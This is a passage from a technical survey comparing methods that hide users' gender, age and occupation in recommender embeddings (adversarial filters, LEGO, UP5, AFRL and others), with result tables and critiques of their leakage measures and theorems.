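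The researchers tried six values of λ for each attribute, from 0 to 800, giving 36 combinations. Setting one λ to zero removes only the other attribute. They used MovieLens-1M and LFM-2b-100k, a music dataset with 8,663 users. All figures in the table are percentages. Age error uses a normalised age scale, and a larger error means less leakage.

| Dataset and removal | NDCG@10 | Probe's balanced accuracy for gender | Probe's age error |
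|---|---|---|---|
| **MovieLens-1M** | | | |
| None | 62.72 | 69.81 | 14.45 |
| Gender | 61.15 | 59.05 | 14.52 |
| Age | 62.51 | 69.33 | 17.10 |
| Both, best setting for gender | 61.21 | 57.14 | 16.91 |
| Both, best setting for age | 61.05 | 59.02 | 17.09 |
| **LFM-2b-100k** | | | |
| None | 47.46 | 67.00 | 4.28 |
| Gender | 46.52 | 53.03 | 4.32 |
| Age | 47.42 | 68.02 | 4.37 |
| Both, best setting for gender | 45.88 | 52.81 | 4.33 |
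| Both, best setting for age | 46.77 | 53.37 | 4.40 |

Hiding two attributes together lowered NDCG by more than the sum of their separate losses in only one of four comparisons. On MovieLens-1M, hiding gender lowered NDCG by 1.57 points and hiding age lowered it by 0.21, a total of 1.78. Hiding both lowered it by 1.51 or 1.67, slightly less than the sum. On the music data, the separate losses were 0.94 and 0.04, a total of 0.98, while hiding both lowered NDCG by 1.58 in one setting and 0.69 in the other.

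For each row, the researchers chose the setting that removed the named attribute most strongly, regardless of its effect on NDCG. A setting with almost the same leakage might have kept more accuracy, so the 1.58 could partly reflect that choice. The results varied between the five test groups of users, with a standard deviation of about 1 point of NDCG on MovieLens-1M and 0.2 to 0.3 points on the music data.

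In the geometric picture, losses roughly add up when the attributes are at right angles. Gender and age do look nearly unrelated on MovieLens-1M, where hiding gender alone barely changed the age error and hiding age alone barely changed the probe's accuracy for gender. The geometry is only an analogy for a neural recommender, but it suggests that this pair was an easy case. Age and occupation, which overlap in categories such as students and retired people, could give quite different results.

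There is also little sign of conflicting gradients. Conflict should have made gender removal worse, but on MovieLens-1M, the probe's balanced accuracy for gender was 57.14% when the recommender also hid age and 59.05% when it didn't. The improvement may be luck, since the standard deviations exceed 5 points and the researchers could choose from 25 settings that hid both attributes but only five that hid gender alone. Hiding age did reduce recommendation accuracy further, as NDCG was higher across the range of gender λ values when the age λ was zero.

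*LEGO* reports a later test of the same method with three attributes and three backbones. The test ranks a hidden film against the whole catalogue, with λ fixed at 600.

| NDCG@10 on MovieLens-1M | None | Gender | Gender and age | Gender, age and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultVAE | 4.40% | 2.37% | 2.13% | 2.30% |
| Graph backbone | 4.60% | 2.20% | 2.30% | 2.20% |
| Neural backbone | 4.10% | 4.27% | 4.10% | 4.00% |

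With MultVAE, hiding gender alone reduced NDCG by 46%, compared with 2.5% in the original experiments. The two studies differ in their test, data preparation and choice of λ, so the gap has no single obvious cause. Adding age and occupation made little further difference on any backbone, so where adversarial training lowered accuracy substantially, most of the loss came with the first attribute.

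### Correcting one attribute can disturb another

A refitted linear projection can't reintroduce gender information because it applies the same map to every user, but methods that adjust each group of users differently might.

*Robust Reputation Independence in Ranking Systems for Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Ramos, Boratto and Marras, 2022) studies systems that show everyone the same ranking. These systems weight each person's ratings by a reputation score, which is higher for people whose ratings agree with the community's. On MovieLens-1M, men had higher average reputations than women, and older users generally had higher averages than younger users. To correct for gender, the researchers rescaled the scores so that women and men had the same average and spread, but the differences between age groups remained.

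Correcting for age after gender can disturb the gender correction. Raising young users' scores also raises the average of whichever gender has more young users. When Ramos and colleagues corrected for gender and then age, women ended with an average reputation of 0.906088 and men with 0.906067. They treat this as a counterexample proving that correcting attributes one at a time need not leave both corrected. The remaining gap of about 0.00002 is negligible in practice, compared with gaps of up to 0.016 between age groups before any correction.

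Rescaling every combination of gender and age, such as women aged 25 to 34, made all the averages equal. Adding occupation produced 195 groups of more than two users. The ranking's error in predicting ratings, which were scaled to a maximum of 1, hardly changed. Its RMSE was 0.1962 before correction, 0.1949 after correcting for gender and age together, and 0.1962 after also correcting for occupation. This is weak evidence about personalised recommenders, though, because the ranking is the same for everyone and so contains no information about individual tastes that the correction could remove.

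Larger side effects appear in ordinary classifiers. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 fairness methods on five datasets, with tasks such as predicting income or loan default. It measured differences in outcomes between groups, not leakage. Improving fairness for one attribute made it worse for the other in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 29.1% the harm was large and statistically significant. For adversarial training, the figures were 64.2% and 40.0%.

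One of the worst methods gives favourable decisions to disadvantaged groups when the classifier is unsure. If engineers apply it to sex alone, borderline white women gain and borderline non-white men lose, which widens the racial gap. Harm was less common in datasets where people advantaged on one attribute also tended to be advantaged on the other.

Chen and colleagues corrected both attributes together, because reweighting the training data to balance sex and then reweighting it again for race would undo the first balance. Correcting two attributes instead of one raised the average loss of accuracy from 2.1% to 2.4%. Most of the extra loss appeared in F1, which is more sensitive to rare outcomes and fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%.

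In recommenders, removing attributes one at a time may do harm mainly by leaving more sensitive information exposed. *LEGO* applied a single-attribute method to one, two and then three attributes in turn. The average loss of NDCG@10 was 5.5%, 5.5% and 6.7%, respectively, while the average reduction in the probe's balanced accuracy shrank from 25% to 23% and then 14%.

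## Removing several attributes jointly

Users of a film recommender may want it to ignore different attributes, such as gender, age, or age and occupation together. Training a separate model for every combination would be impractical, so in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, Bose and Hamilton (2019) trained one filter per attribute and combined whichever filters a user asked for. Later methods also handle each attribute separately, but they remove its information and combine the results in different ways.

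### Averaging filters that train together

Each filter is a small neural network that turns a user embedding into a new one of the same length. For a requested set S of attributes, the recommender uses the average of the filters' outputs:

new embedding = (1/|S|) × Σ *f*ₖ(original embedding), summed over the attributes *k* in S.

At every training step, each attribute has a 50% chance of being in S. For each attribute in S, a classifier is trained to predict it from the average. The filters learn to make these classifiers fail while still predicting ratings well.

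Averaging separately filtered copies brings each attribute back. Training the filters together prevents this, but it hurts users who ask to remove only one attribute. When a user asks to remove only gender, the gender filter's output must have no covariance with gender. When a user asks to remove both gender and age, the average of the two filters' outputs must also have no covariance with gender. Since the gender filter's output has none, the age filter's output must have none either. By the same argument, the gender filter must remove age. If training fully succeeded, every filter would remove the linear signal of every attribute, and a user who asked the system to ignore only gender would also lose the benefit of age in their recommendations.

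On MovieLens-1M, the filters that trained together hid each attribute slightly better than models that each hid only one. The scores for age and occupation are the share of users that the probe labelled correctly:

| Attribute | No removal | Model hiding only this attribute | Filters trained together | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.500 |
| Age | 41.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 36.7% |
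| Occupation | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

Joint removal raised RMSE by 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01 stars, although the paper's text gives the loss on its two social datasets as roughly 10%. The system that Ramos and colleagues corrected, which shows everyone the same ranking, had an error of about 0.98 stars on MovieLens-1M. The tests differ, but this suggests that joint removal eliminated most of the benefit of personalisation.

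Bose and Hamilton attribute the stronger removal to correlations between gender, age and occupation, but their adversaries, with λ set to 1,000, may instead have removed much of the information in the embeddings. Their model that hid only age also cut the AUC for gender to 0.541, almost as low as in the model built to hide gender. In the AdvXMultVAE experiments on the same dataset, however, hiding either age or gender barely affected the other.

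They also tested Freebase15k-237, a collection of facts in which the model has to predict missing links, such as which award a person was nominated for. The "sensitive" attributes were three common labels for the type of thing an entry describes. Accuracy here is the average rank of the correct answer, so lower is better:

| | Mean rank | Probe's AUC for the three labels |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 285 | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 |
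| Separate models, each hiding one label | 320 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81 |
| Filters trained together | 542 | 0.77, 0.79, 0.81 |

The separate models had an easier task, since each had to hide only one label. But if each lost about 35 places, the three losses add up to 105, while joint removal lost 257. Accuracy losses therefore compounded here, and the labels remained easy to predict. Freebase is a difficult test because an entry's type is highly relevant to its links. An entry for a river, for example, can't have the award nominations that an entry for a person can.

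A third dataset recorded which Reddit communities about 366,000 people had commented in. Bose and Hamilton treated ten popular communities as sensitive, so the model had to hide whether a user had commented in each one. This time the jointly trained filters hid the attributes less well than separate models and were slightly less accurate. They still worked on combinations of attributes that were not used in training. When Bose and Hamilton left out 10% of the combinations, the probe's average AUC on those was only 0.025 worse than on the others.

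### A filter for every combination

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, compared averaged filters with the more expensive alternative of training a separate filter for every combination. They tested both on MovieLens-1M, ranking each user's hidden film against 100 films the user hadn't rated. With a matrix-factorisation backbone that includes offsets for users and films, the relative losses of NDCG@5 were:

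| Attributes removed | One filter per combination | Averaged filters |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Age | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Occupation | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Gender and age | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Gender and occupation | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Age and occupation | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The first method's accuracy loss grows with each attribute removed, reaching 7.8% for all three. This is less than the 12.4% sum of the losses from removing each attribute alone, so the losses accumulate but partly overlap.

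Averaged filters lose more accuracy than dedicated filters when a user picks only one attribute to remove. Li, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the same effect as in the covariance argument above. Training on the average forces the gender filter to remove some information about age, whereas dedicated filters never train on each other's attributes.

Averaged filters lose less accuracy when a user picks two attributes than when the user picks one. Perhaps each filter deletes some information that the other keeps, so their average retains more information, possibly including the sensitive attributes. The published leakage figures are too coarse to test this, because they give one AUC per attribute and method instead of one per combination of attributes. With this backbone, averaged filters cut the AUC for gender from 0.787 to 0.552, and dedicated filters cut it to 0.535. Across two datasets,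 four backbones and three attributes, dedicated filters left less leakage than averaged filters in 17 of 24 cases.

The other dataset, of insurance purchases, has only 1,231 users and 21 products. With one neural backbone, hiding gender, marital status and occupation lowered NDCG@3 by 1.3% with a dedicated filter and by 2.5% with averaged filters. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend dedicated filters when there are few attributes and averaged filters when there are too many combinations to train a filter for each.

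### Mixing learned prompts

Language-model recommenders have no table of user embeddings to filter. *UP5* (Hua, Ge and colleagues, 2023) modified one such recommender, P5, which takes a question about which of 100 films a numbered user would like to watch and outputs a film's number. A classifier could predict users' gender and age from P5's hidden vectors at the position of the user's number, even though the training text never mentions either attribute and asking the model about them in words revealed nothing.

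Hua and colleagues keep the language model's weights fixed and train a *prompt* for each attribute, a short series of vectors that is placed before the input and need not correspond to words. One part of the prompt is trained to defeat the classifier and another to preserve recommendation quality. To hide several attributes, they merge the prompts into one using a single attention layer, which computes weighted combinations of its inputs. They can therefore hide a new combination of attributes without training new prompts.

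The untouched model put the right film first for 20.57% of MovieLens-1M users. The results after removal were:

| Attributes removed | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | Probe's average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 16.38% | 65.82% | 0.542 |
| Age | 21.22% | 67.30% | 0.529 |
| Occupation | 21.00% | 69.49% | 0.500 |
| Gender and age | 16.33% | 66.89% | 0.542 |
| Gender and occupation | 18.67% | 66.39% | 0.521 |
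| Age and occupation | 21.37% | 68.40% | 0.500 |
| All three | 20.18% | 66.78% | 0.532 |

Hiding gender alone reduced Hit@1 by a fifth, while hiding gender, age and occupation together reduced it by only 2%. The three-attribute model also has to hide gender, so removing gender can't explain the gender-only model's large loss. The two models' Hit@10 scores differ by only one percentage point, so much of the gap is in which good film each model ranks first.

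Extra training probably explains part of the pattern. The prompts are trained to improve recommendations as well as to hide attributes, and Hua and colleagues found that longer prompts generally improved accuracy but left more leakage. Merging three prompts also adds an attention layer. The original model had neither the extra training nor the added layer, which may be why hiding age, occupation or both gave a higher Hit@1 than no removal. A fairer baseline would be the same model with a prompt trained only to recommend.

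The leakage figures also need care, because an AUC of exactly 0.500 can mean either that the attribute is gone or that the probe failed to learn and gives every user the same score. In another test, Hua and colleagues trained the removal prompts against a weaker opponent, a prompt trained to make the model state the attribute. That opponent's performance fell to chance, but a classifier could still detect the attribute.

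They also reran the averaged filters of Li, Chen and colleagues on two backbones. With plain matrix factorisation, Hit@1 was 15.6 to 17.4% after removing single attributes and 15.1% after removing all three, and the average AUC for all three was 0.565. With SimpleX, the average AUC was 0.652, and hiding age alone left an AUC of 0.793. The same removal method can therefore hide attributes fairly well in one recommender and barely at all in another.

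### How LEGO cleans and mixes embeddings

*LEGO* separates the two jobs that the earlier methods train together. It starts from a finished recommender and proceeds as follows:

1. Make one copy of all the user embeddings for each sensitive attribute.
2. Train a small network to predict the attribute from its copy.
3. Adjust the copy to reduce an estimate of the mutual information between embedding and attribute.
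4. If the copy has moved further than a distance ε from the original, pull it straight back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then mix the copies with learned weights that are positive and add up to 1.

The estimate in step 3 is the difference between two averages. The first is over the log-probabilities that the network assigns to each user's true attribute. The second is over the log-probabilities it assigns, for the same user, to the attributes of randomly drawn users. If the embedding holds no information about gender, the network assigns a user's true gender no higher probability on average than a randomly drawn user's gender, and the difference is zero.

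Suppose half of the users are women and the network gives Ana a probability of 0.832 of being a woman. Her contribution to the estimate is

ln 0.832 − ½(ln 0.832 + ln 0.168) = 0.80.

LEGO's estimate avoids a weakness of adversarial training, which is that the gradient shrinks when the classifier becomes very confident. When the earlier classifier multiplied Ana's first number by −10, its gradient shrank to 0.003, while the gradient of LEGO's estimate would have a size of 5. However, the estimate is a reliable upper limit on the true mutual information only if the network predicts the attribute well. If the network predicts poorly, the estimate can understate the leakage.

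Step 4 protects accuracy by limiting how far the embeddings move. If step 3 moved Ana from (−0.8, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.5), she would move a distance of 0.9. A limit of 0.5 would leave her at (−0.3, 0.5), still on the women's side. LEGO applies the limit to all users' embeddings taken together, but it still trades privacy against accuracy. In the paper's tests, a looser limit generally reduced both leakage and accuracy. None of the steps uses the recommendation error, so LEGO treats a move that scrambles a user's ranking the same as an equally long move that leaves it intact.

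Step 5 learns only one weight per attribute by minimising the sum of the estimates for all the attributes. If an operator has already cleaned copies for gender and age and now has to hide occupation too, it only has to clean one more copy and learn three weights. Cleaning can run in parallel, so hiding three attributes took only slightly longer than hiding one.

The researchers also replaced each half of the method in turn. They used a neural backbone on MovieLens-1M and hid gender, age and occupation:

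| Version | NDCG@10 | Probe's average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 4.10% | 51.3% |
| Copies cleaned by another method, learned weights | 3.24% | 47.7% |
| LEGO's copies, equal weights | 3.96% | 45.6% |
| LEGO | 4.00% | 41.6% |

Chance is 29.4%, the average of 50% for gender, 33.3% for three age groups and 4.8% for 21 occupations. Equal weights removed about a quarter of the leakage above chance. Learned weights removed 44%, so the choice of weights clearly matters, but more than half of the leakage remained.

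### What LEGO's theorem guarantees

*LEGO* offers a theorem as a guarantee that mixing can hide all the attributes at once. Let P₁ be the total mutual information with *k* attributes that remains after cleaning each copy separately and then choosing the best weights. Let P₂ be the lowest total that anyone could reach by choosing the copies and the weights together, within the same distance ε of the original. Then

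|P₁ − P₂| ≤ 2*k*L(C + 2ε).

C is a limit on the size of the original embeddings. L is a limit on how much the mutual information can change when the embeddings move by one unit.

The theorem limits the gap between the two procedures, but not the leakage itself. If even the best embeddings within distance ε reveal gender, P₁ and P₂ can be close together and both high. The theorem also doesn't cover recommendation accuracy.

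The theorem is also too weak to show that cleaning works. If several points are all within ε of the original, so is any weighted average of them. Two such averages are at most 2ε apart, so the assumption about L already limits the gap to 2*k*Lε, whatever the cleaning does. The theorem's inequality therefore also holds for uncleaned embeddings, which still have all their leakage.

The assumption about L is itself doubtful. Suppose all users have identical embeddings, which reveal nothing. Adding 0.001, or even 0.000001, to one number in every woman's embedding makes gender perfectly predictable. Mutual information can therefore jump from zero to its maximum after an arbitrarily small change to the embeddings, so no finite L is large enough.

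Bose and Hamilton point out that hiding each attribute need not hide their combination. This is a further gap in every method in this section that hides attributes one by one. For example, a number could be 1 for younger women and older men and −1 for everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the number reveals neither gender nor age. But anyone who already knows a user's gender can use the number to work out their age group.

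The paper's measurements are more informative than the theorem. On the two MovieLens datasets, the estimated leakage after cleaning the copies separately was only 2 to 4% higher than after cleaning everything together. On MovieLens-1M with a graph backbone, the estimates were 0.786 for separate cleaning and 0.754 for joint cleaning. Separate cleaning therefore does little harm by this measure. However, the estimates don't closely match the probe's results. On MovieLens-1M, the neural backbone had the lowest estimate of the three backbones, but the probe's balanced accuracy was highest on it.

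### Lost accuracy or incomplete removal

*LEGO* compares four methods with three backbones on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and the short-video dataset KuaiSAR. The first baseline adds random noise. The second is AdvXMultVAE, and the researchers adapted its joint adversaries to the other backbones. The third takes one attribute after another and aligns the distributions of the different groups.

| Method | Average loss of NDCG@10 | Average cut in the probe's balanced accuracy |
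|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.17% | 12.77% |
| Joint adversaries | 30.30% | 18.37% |
| Sequential alignment | 5.64% | 20.84% |
| LEGO | 3.43% | 24.31% |

When the results are averaged this way, LEGO is best on both measures. Oddly, it lost 3.92% of NDCG@10 with one attribute, 4.08% with two and only 1.99% with three.

Part of this decline in accuracy loss comes from the choice of datasets. KuaiSAR has only two attributes, so the three-attribute average leaves it out. On the MovieLens datasets alone, the loss still declines, but more smoothly, from 4.5% to 3.3% to 2.0%. LEGO may also be removing less of the sensitive information.

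The published cuts in balanced accuracy obscure this, because chance falls from 50% for gender to 29.4% for the average of three attributes. Perfect removal would cut the probe's accuracy by 27% with one attribute and by 36% with three. It is clearer to ask what share of the leakage above chance each method removed. On the MovieLens datasets, the table's results work out as follows:

| Method | NDCG@10 lost with 1, 2 and 3 attributes | Leakage removed with 1, 2 and 3 attributes |
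|---|---|---|
| Joint adversaries | 25%, 30%, 32% | 67%, 64%, 70% |
| Sequential alignment | 6.2%, 6.3%, 6.7% | 90%, 57%, 38% |
| LEGO | 4.5%, 3.3%, 2.0% | 100%, 78%, 65% |

LEGO does remove less, and averaging is a likely reason for both trends. If three cleaned copies each move a distance *d* from the original, in directions at right angles to each other, their equal-weight average is only *d*/√3, or 0.58*d*, from the original. The average also keeps only a third of the change that hid each attribute. Being closer to the original than any of the copies helps the mixture's accuracy but brings back leakage.

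This explanation fits MovieLens-1M best. There, the share of leakage removed fell from 97% with one attribute to 57% with two and 47% with three, while the accuracy loss was 1.8%, 3.3% and 1.5%. On MovieLens-100K, LEGO still removed 92% of the leakage with three attributes, yet its accuracy loss fell from 6.0% to 2.2%. The 92% may overstate how well the attributes are hidden, because the dataset has only 943 users and several of the probe's scores were well below chance. Such scores can occur when a method balances the groups over all users, including those in the probe's test. Any difference that remains among the training users must then reverse among the test users, so the probe learns the wrong rule.

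Age might also be harder to hide than gender, in which case removal would look weaker once age was added, with or without mixing. The researchers didn't test age alone, but they did test gender and occupation both separately and together, and in that case mixing brought back some of the information about both.

Most of sequential alignment's accuracy loss on these datasets comes from one case, the graph backbone on MovieLens-1M, where NDCG@10 fell from 4.60% to 3.00% when the method hid gender and stayed at that level as it hid more attributes. In the other five MovieLens cases combined, sequential alignment lost 2.4%, 2.4% and 2.9% of its accuracy when removing one, two and three attributes, while LEGO lost 4.9%, 3.1% and 2.0%. Outside that one case, then, LEGO loses less accuracy only when removing three attributes.

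In these tests, the main effect of removing more attributes was less complete removal. With sequential alignment, NDCG barely changed after the first attribute, but the share of leakage removed fell from 90% to 38%, a decline that an operator who watched only NDCG would miss. Joint adversaries removed about the same share however many attributes they had to hide, but their accuracy loss grew from 25% to 32%, which is still far less than three times the loss for one attribute. Of the experiments here, only the Freebase results suggest a joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses.

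## Keeping the non-sensitive signal during removal

LEGO protects accuracy only by limiting how much the user embeddings can change. Other methods also specify what information the embedding must keep, as SPLICE does for linear projections. Neural methods can protect more than the few targets chosen in SPLICE. Some methods change the training data instead of the embedding.

A removal method may lose little accuracy for two reasons. It may separate users' tastes from the sensitive attribute more cleanly, which reduces the avoidable loss. Or it may remove only part of the attribute, which can also preserve accuracy that full removal would unavoidably lose, but gives users less protection.

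### Splitting the embedding in two

Zhao, Wu and colleagues proposed the splitting approach in 2023, in *Fair Representation Learning for Recommendation*. It divides each user's embedding into a sensitive part, S, and a non-sensitive part, P, and recommends from P alone. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, build on this scheme. They choose the two parts to minimise

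−I(S; A) + I(S; P) − I(P; R | S),

where I is mutual information, A is the attribute and R is the user's record of interactions. The terms work as follows:

- **−I(S; A)** makes S carry as much information about gender as possible.
- **I(S; P)** stops P from repeating anything that is in S.
- **−I(P; R | S)** makes P carry information about which films the user watches, beyond what S already supplies.

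No term compares P with gender directly. If S determines gender completely and shares no information with P, then P can't reveal gender. But if S misses part of the gender signal, P can keep that part, and the third term even favors keeping it when it helps predict films.

Another weakness of the third term is that it measures how useful P is to someone who knows S, while the recommender ranks films without S. Take the earlier example of a film that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men like. Let S be gender, and let P be 1 for women who like the film and men who don't, and 0 for everyone else. P is 1 for 60% of each gender, so knowing P doesn't help predict gender. Anyone who knows a user's gender can tell from P whether the user likes the film, so the third term reaches its maximum of 0.97 bits. The objective is then as low as it can go, but P doesn't help predict taste without S, because half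 of the people with P = 1 like the film, and so do half of those with P = 0.

Xin and colleagues estimate the term in a way that makes this outcome unlikely. They first train an ordinary recommender, then pull P + 0.1 × S towards that recommender's embedding of the same user and away from its embeddings of other users. Unless S is much longer than P, P has to resemble the ordinary embedding with little help from S. That keeps P useful, but the ordinary embedding also contains gender information, so the third term partly works against the second.

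### Guessing gender from film titles

The first term requires each user's gender, which many platforms never ask for. Xin and colleagues therefore use a language model, Llama 3 8B, to infer it from the titles the user has watched. The model generates several personas with different backgrounds and makes the inference as each one in turn. A final step summarises the personas' reasons.

Training then fits S to these guesses. Because the guesses are often wrong, the method learns a table for each invented person of how often that person mistakes women for men or men for women. It keeps the tables of similar people similar and pulls S towards a numerical encoding of the written reasons. Replacing the guesses with random labels left more gender information in the embeddings.

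On MovieLens-1M, a majority vote of the invented people identified gender correctly for 76.4% of users, compared with 71.7% for labelling everyone a man. That accuracy and the reported F1 score imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.71, assuming that F1 treats men as the positive class. The probe that Ganhör and colleagues trained on real labels reached 0.707, so the language model, without any labels, found about as much gender information in the titles.

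The guesses rely on stereotypes. In one published example, the summary labeled a user female because the history included Disney classics and romantic comedies but no action films. A man with the same history would presumably get the same label. S therefore learns something closer to whether a user's viewing fits a female stereotype than to gender itself.

The table compares the finished method with the unmodified backbone. The last column is the share of the probe's AUC above 0.5 that the method removed.

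| Data and backbone | NDCG@20, before → after | Change | AUC for gender, before → after | Leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, matrix factorisation | 0.231 → 0.230 | −0.6% | 0.716 → 0.597 | 55% |
| MovieLens-1M, graph | 0.238 → 0.226 | −4.9% | 0.713 → 0.625 | 41% |
| Last.fm-360K, matrix factorisation | 0.171 → 0.154 | −10.2% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 24% |
| Last.fm-360K, graph | 0.192 → 0.180 | −6.4% | 0.682 → 0.655 | 15% |

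The first row is a good result because the method removed more than half of the leakage with almost no loss of accuracy. The music results are worse on both counts, so the method does not reliably produce cleaner separation. The language model's predictions were also less accurate on the music data, at 71.5%. For the 21 occupations on MovieLens-1M, the method removed 16% of the leakage with matrix factorisation and 6% with the graph backbone. NDCG rose slightly, but there was little accuracy to lose because the method had removed so little.

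Xin and colleagues also ran FairMI, the original splitting method, with labels obtained by clustering the user embeddings. Those labels were correct for only 58% of MovieLens-1M users. On that dataset, the AUC stayed within 0.005 of its starting value, so the graph backbone lost 4.5% of its NDCG with no real benefit. These results reflect the poor labels and are very weak evidence of how FairMI would perform with real ones.

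A fairer comparison is with AFSR, which also needs no labels and works by smoothing the item embeddings. On MovieLens-1M with matrix factorisation, AFSR removed 31% of the leakage and lost 32% of NDCG. The split removed more leakage than AFSR and lost far less NDCG.

### Building the embedding from permitted attributes

*Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* introduced AFRL, which assembles a new embedding from the attributes that a user is happy for the recommender to use. Unlike the method with invented people, it needs to know every attribute of every user it trains on. It starts from a finished recommender and has four parts:

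1. For each attribute, a network extracts an *attribute embedding* from the user embedding. This should hold everything about that attribute and nothing else.
2. Another network extracts a *debiased collaborative embedding*. Training keeps it close to the original embedding while making classifiers fail to predict any attribute from it.
3. When a user asks to hide gender, AFRL replaces the gender embedding with zeros.
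4. A last network merges what remains into one embedding. It learns to produce good rankings with the original recommender, which stays fixed.

Training draws a random combination of hidden attributes for each user, so one model can serve every request.

AFRL is designed for a looser goal than full removal. If a user hides gender but permits occupation, the embedding keeps all the information about occupation, including whatever occupation reveals about gender. The paper argues that other methods lose accuracy by destroying this overlap, and that AFRL preserves it "without loss of fairness". The fairness claim can be strictly true only if the permitted attributes are unrelated to the hidden ones. If 90% of the users in some occupation are men, a probe can use the occupation information in the embedding to predict gender. MovieLens-1M may be a weak test of the claim, since gender and age seem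 nearly unrelated there.

An attribute embedding might also carry information beyond its own attribute. In theory, AFRL penalises the mutual information between the attribute embedding and the original user embedding, but in practice it penalises the attribute embedding's squared length. Shrinking the embedding's values doesn't by itself hide information from a probe, so an occupation embedding could still contain gender information unrelated to occupation.

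These results are from MovieLens-1M, where each model ranks the true film against 99 others. DeepModel is a neural recommender, while SASRec and BERT4Rec also use the order in which a user watched films. When three attributes are hidden, the AUC is an average over gender, age and occupation.

| Backbone | Hidden | NDCG@10, before → after | Change | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepModel | Gender | 0.368 → 0.350 | −4.9% | 0.766 → 0.536 |
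| DeepModel | All three | 0.368 → 0.338 | −8.3% | 0.720 → 0.520 |
| SASRec | Gender | 0.571 → 0.557 | −2.4% | 0.755 → 0.554 |
| SASRec | All three | 0.571 → 0.549 | −3.8% | 0.688 → 0.546 |
| BERT4Rec | Gender | 0.566 → 0.539 | −4.7% | 0.726 → 0.546 |
| BERT4Rec | All three | 0.566 → 0.521 | −8.0% | 0.692 → 0.526 |

On a dataset of ad clicks from the shopping site Taobao, hiding gender reduced NDCG@10 by 2 to 6% across four backbones and left the AUC between 0.52 and 0.59. Hiding gender, age and consumption level together reduced NDCG@10 by 3 to 9%.

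The paper's ablation removes one component at a time. Removing the embeddings of the permitted attributes lowered accuracy but hardly changed leakage. Removing the debiased collaborative embedding lowered accuracy more, so that component matters more for accuracy.

The MovieLens-1M results give a rough idea of how much more accuracy the looser goal keeps. When a user hid all three attributes (gender, age and occupation), the final embedding depended entirely on the collaborative embedding, and AFRL still kept 92 to 96% of the original NDCG. When the user hid only gender, so that age and occupation could contribute, AFRL kept another 1 to 3 percentage points. The looser goal therefore explains only a small part of AFRL's accuracy. Most of it comes from adversarial removal with a penalty for moving away from the original embedding, followed by a network that learns to rank.

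It is harder to tell whether this amounts to better separation. With SASRec and all three attributes hidden, a rival method called PFRec lost 27% of NDCG@10, while AFRL lost 4%. But PFRec removed 91% of the leakage and AFRL only 75%, and removing the last part of an attribute can reduce accuracy the most. In tests that varied λ, the weight on hiding the attributes, no rival beat AFRL on both accuracy and leakage in most cases. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much accuracy AFRL would lose if it had to remove as much leakage as PFRec.

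### Hiding gender only among people with the same taste

As in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, conditional removal requires the embedding to reveal nothing about gender beyond what the user's taste already reveals.

For the film that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men like, the simplest embedding of this kind just records whether the person likes it:

| Embedding | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
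| Likes the film | 60 | 40 |
| Doesn't | 40 | 60 |

Everyone who likes the film has the same embedding, so within that group a probe can't distinguish women from men. The embedding also keeps the full 1 bit of information about taste, whereas full removal would allow at most 0.8 bits. But a probe that isn't given anyone's taste can predict "woman" for everyone in the first row and be right 60% of the time. A recommender that uses this embedding will show the film to 60% of women and 40% of men.

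This condition is a weaker guarantee than full removal, and it preserves accuracy for that reason rather than by better separating sensitive information from the rest. One film reveals only 0.03 bits about gender, but an embedding covers thousands of films, and the information accumulates. An embedding that perfectly recorded all of a user's tastes would satisfy the condition and still reveal gender as accurately as those tastes do.

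Conditional removal would stop a shop from showing science toys to a boy but not to a girl who is equally interested in them, but it would still let a job site show engineering jobs to fewer women because fewer women had clicked on them.

*When Popularity Fails* tries to keep the non-sensitive signal by giving its adversarial classifier a label for whether the user interacted with an item. The paper argues that, at the ideal end point of training, the embedding adds no information about the sensitive attribute beyond what the label gives.

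As published, though, the loss gives the classifier the watched-or-unwatched label but not the item. Knowing that Ana watched a film reveals almost nothing about her gender unless the classifier also knows that the film was a romance. If every user contributes watched and unwatched films in the same proportion, the label carries no information about the user. Hiding gender given the label is then the same as hiding gender outright, and the loss gives no special protection to the taste signals that correlate with gender.

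The accuracy figures don't show whether conditioning helps. On MovieLens-1M, the untouched backbone had a Hit@10 of 6.07%. Adding only the conditional adversary gave 6.15%, so there was no measurable loss. Adding only synthetic histories, which favour the rarely watched films in each user's past, gave 7.92%, and adding both gave 8.01%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the histories. The adversary had a weight of only 0.001, and raising it to 0.1 in the full method cut Hit@10 to 6.98%. The paper doesn't test an ordinary adversary at the same weights, so the low weight alone might explain why accuracy didn't fall.

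The evidence on leakage is even weaker, because the paper reports only the loss of the classifier used in training, with no separate probe. That loss settled near 0.693, which is what a classifier gets by giving both genders a probability of 50%. But a classifier that gave every MovieLens-1M user a 72% chance of being a man would have a loss of about 0.60. Unless training balanced the genders, the paper's classifier did worse than this constant guess, and a properly trained probe might well predict gender better. The paper also reports that "demographic parity" doubled, but on MovieLens-1M the groups in that measure are film genres, so it doesn't show how recommendations differ between women and men.

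### Down-weighting the interactions that reveal gender

Another option is to give less weight to the particular viewings that add gender information to a user's embedding. This suits graph recommenders, which build each user's embedding partly from the films the user watched and the other people who watched them. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find these viewings in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*.

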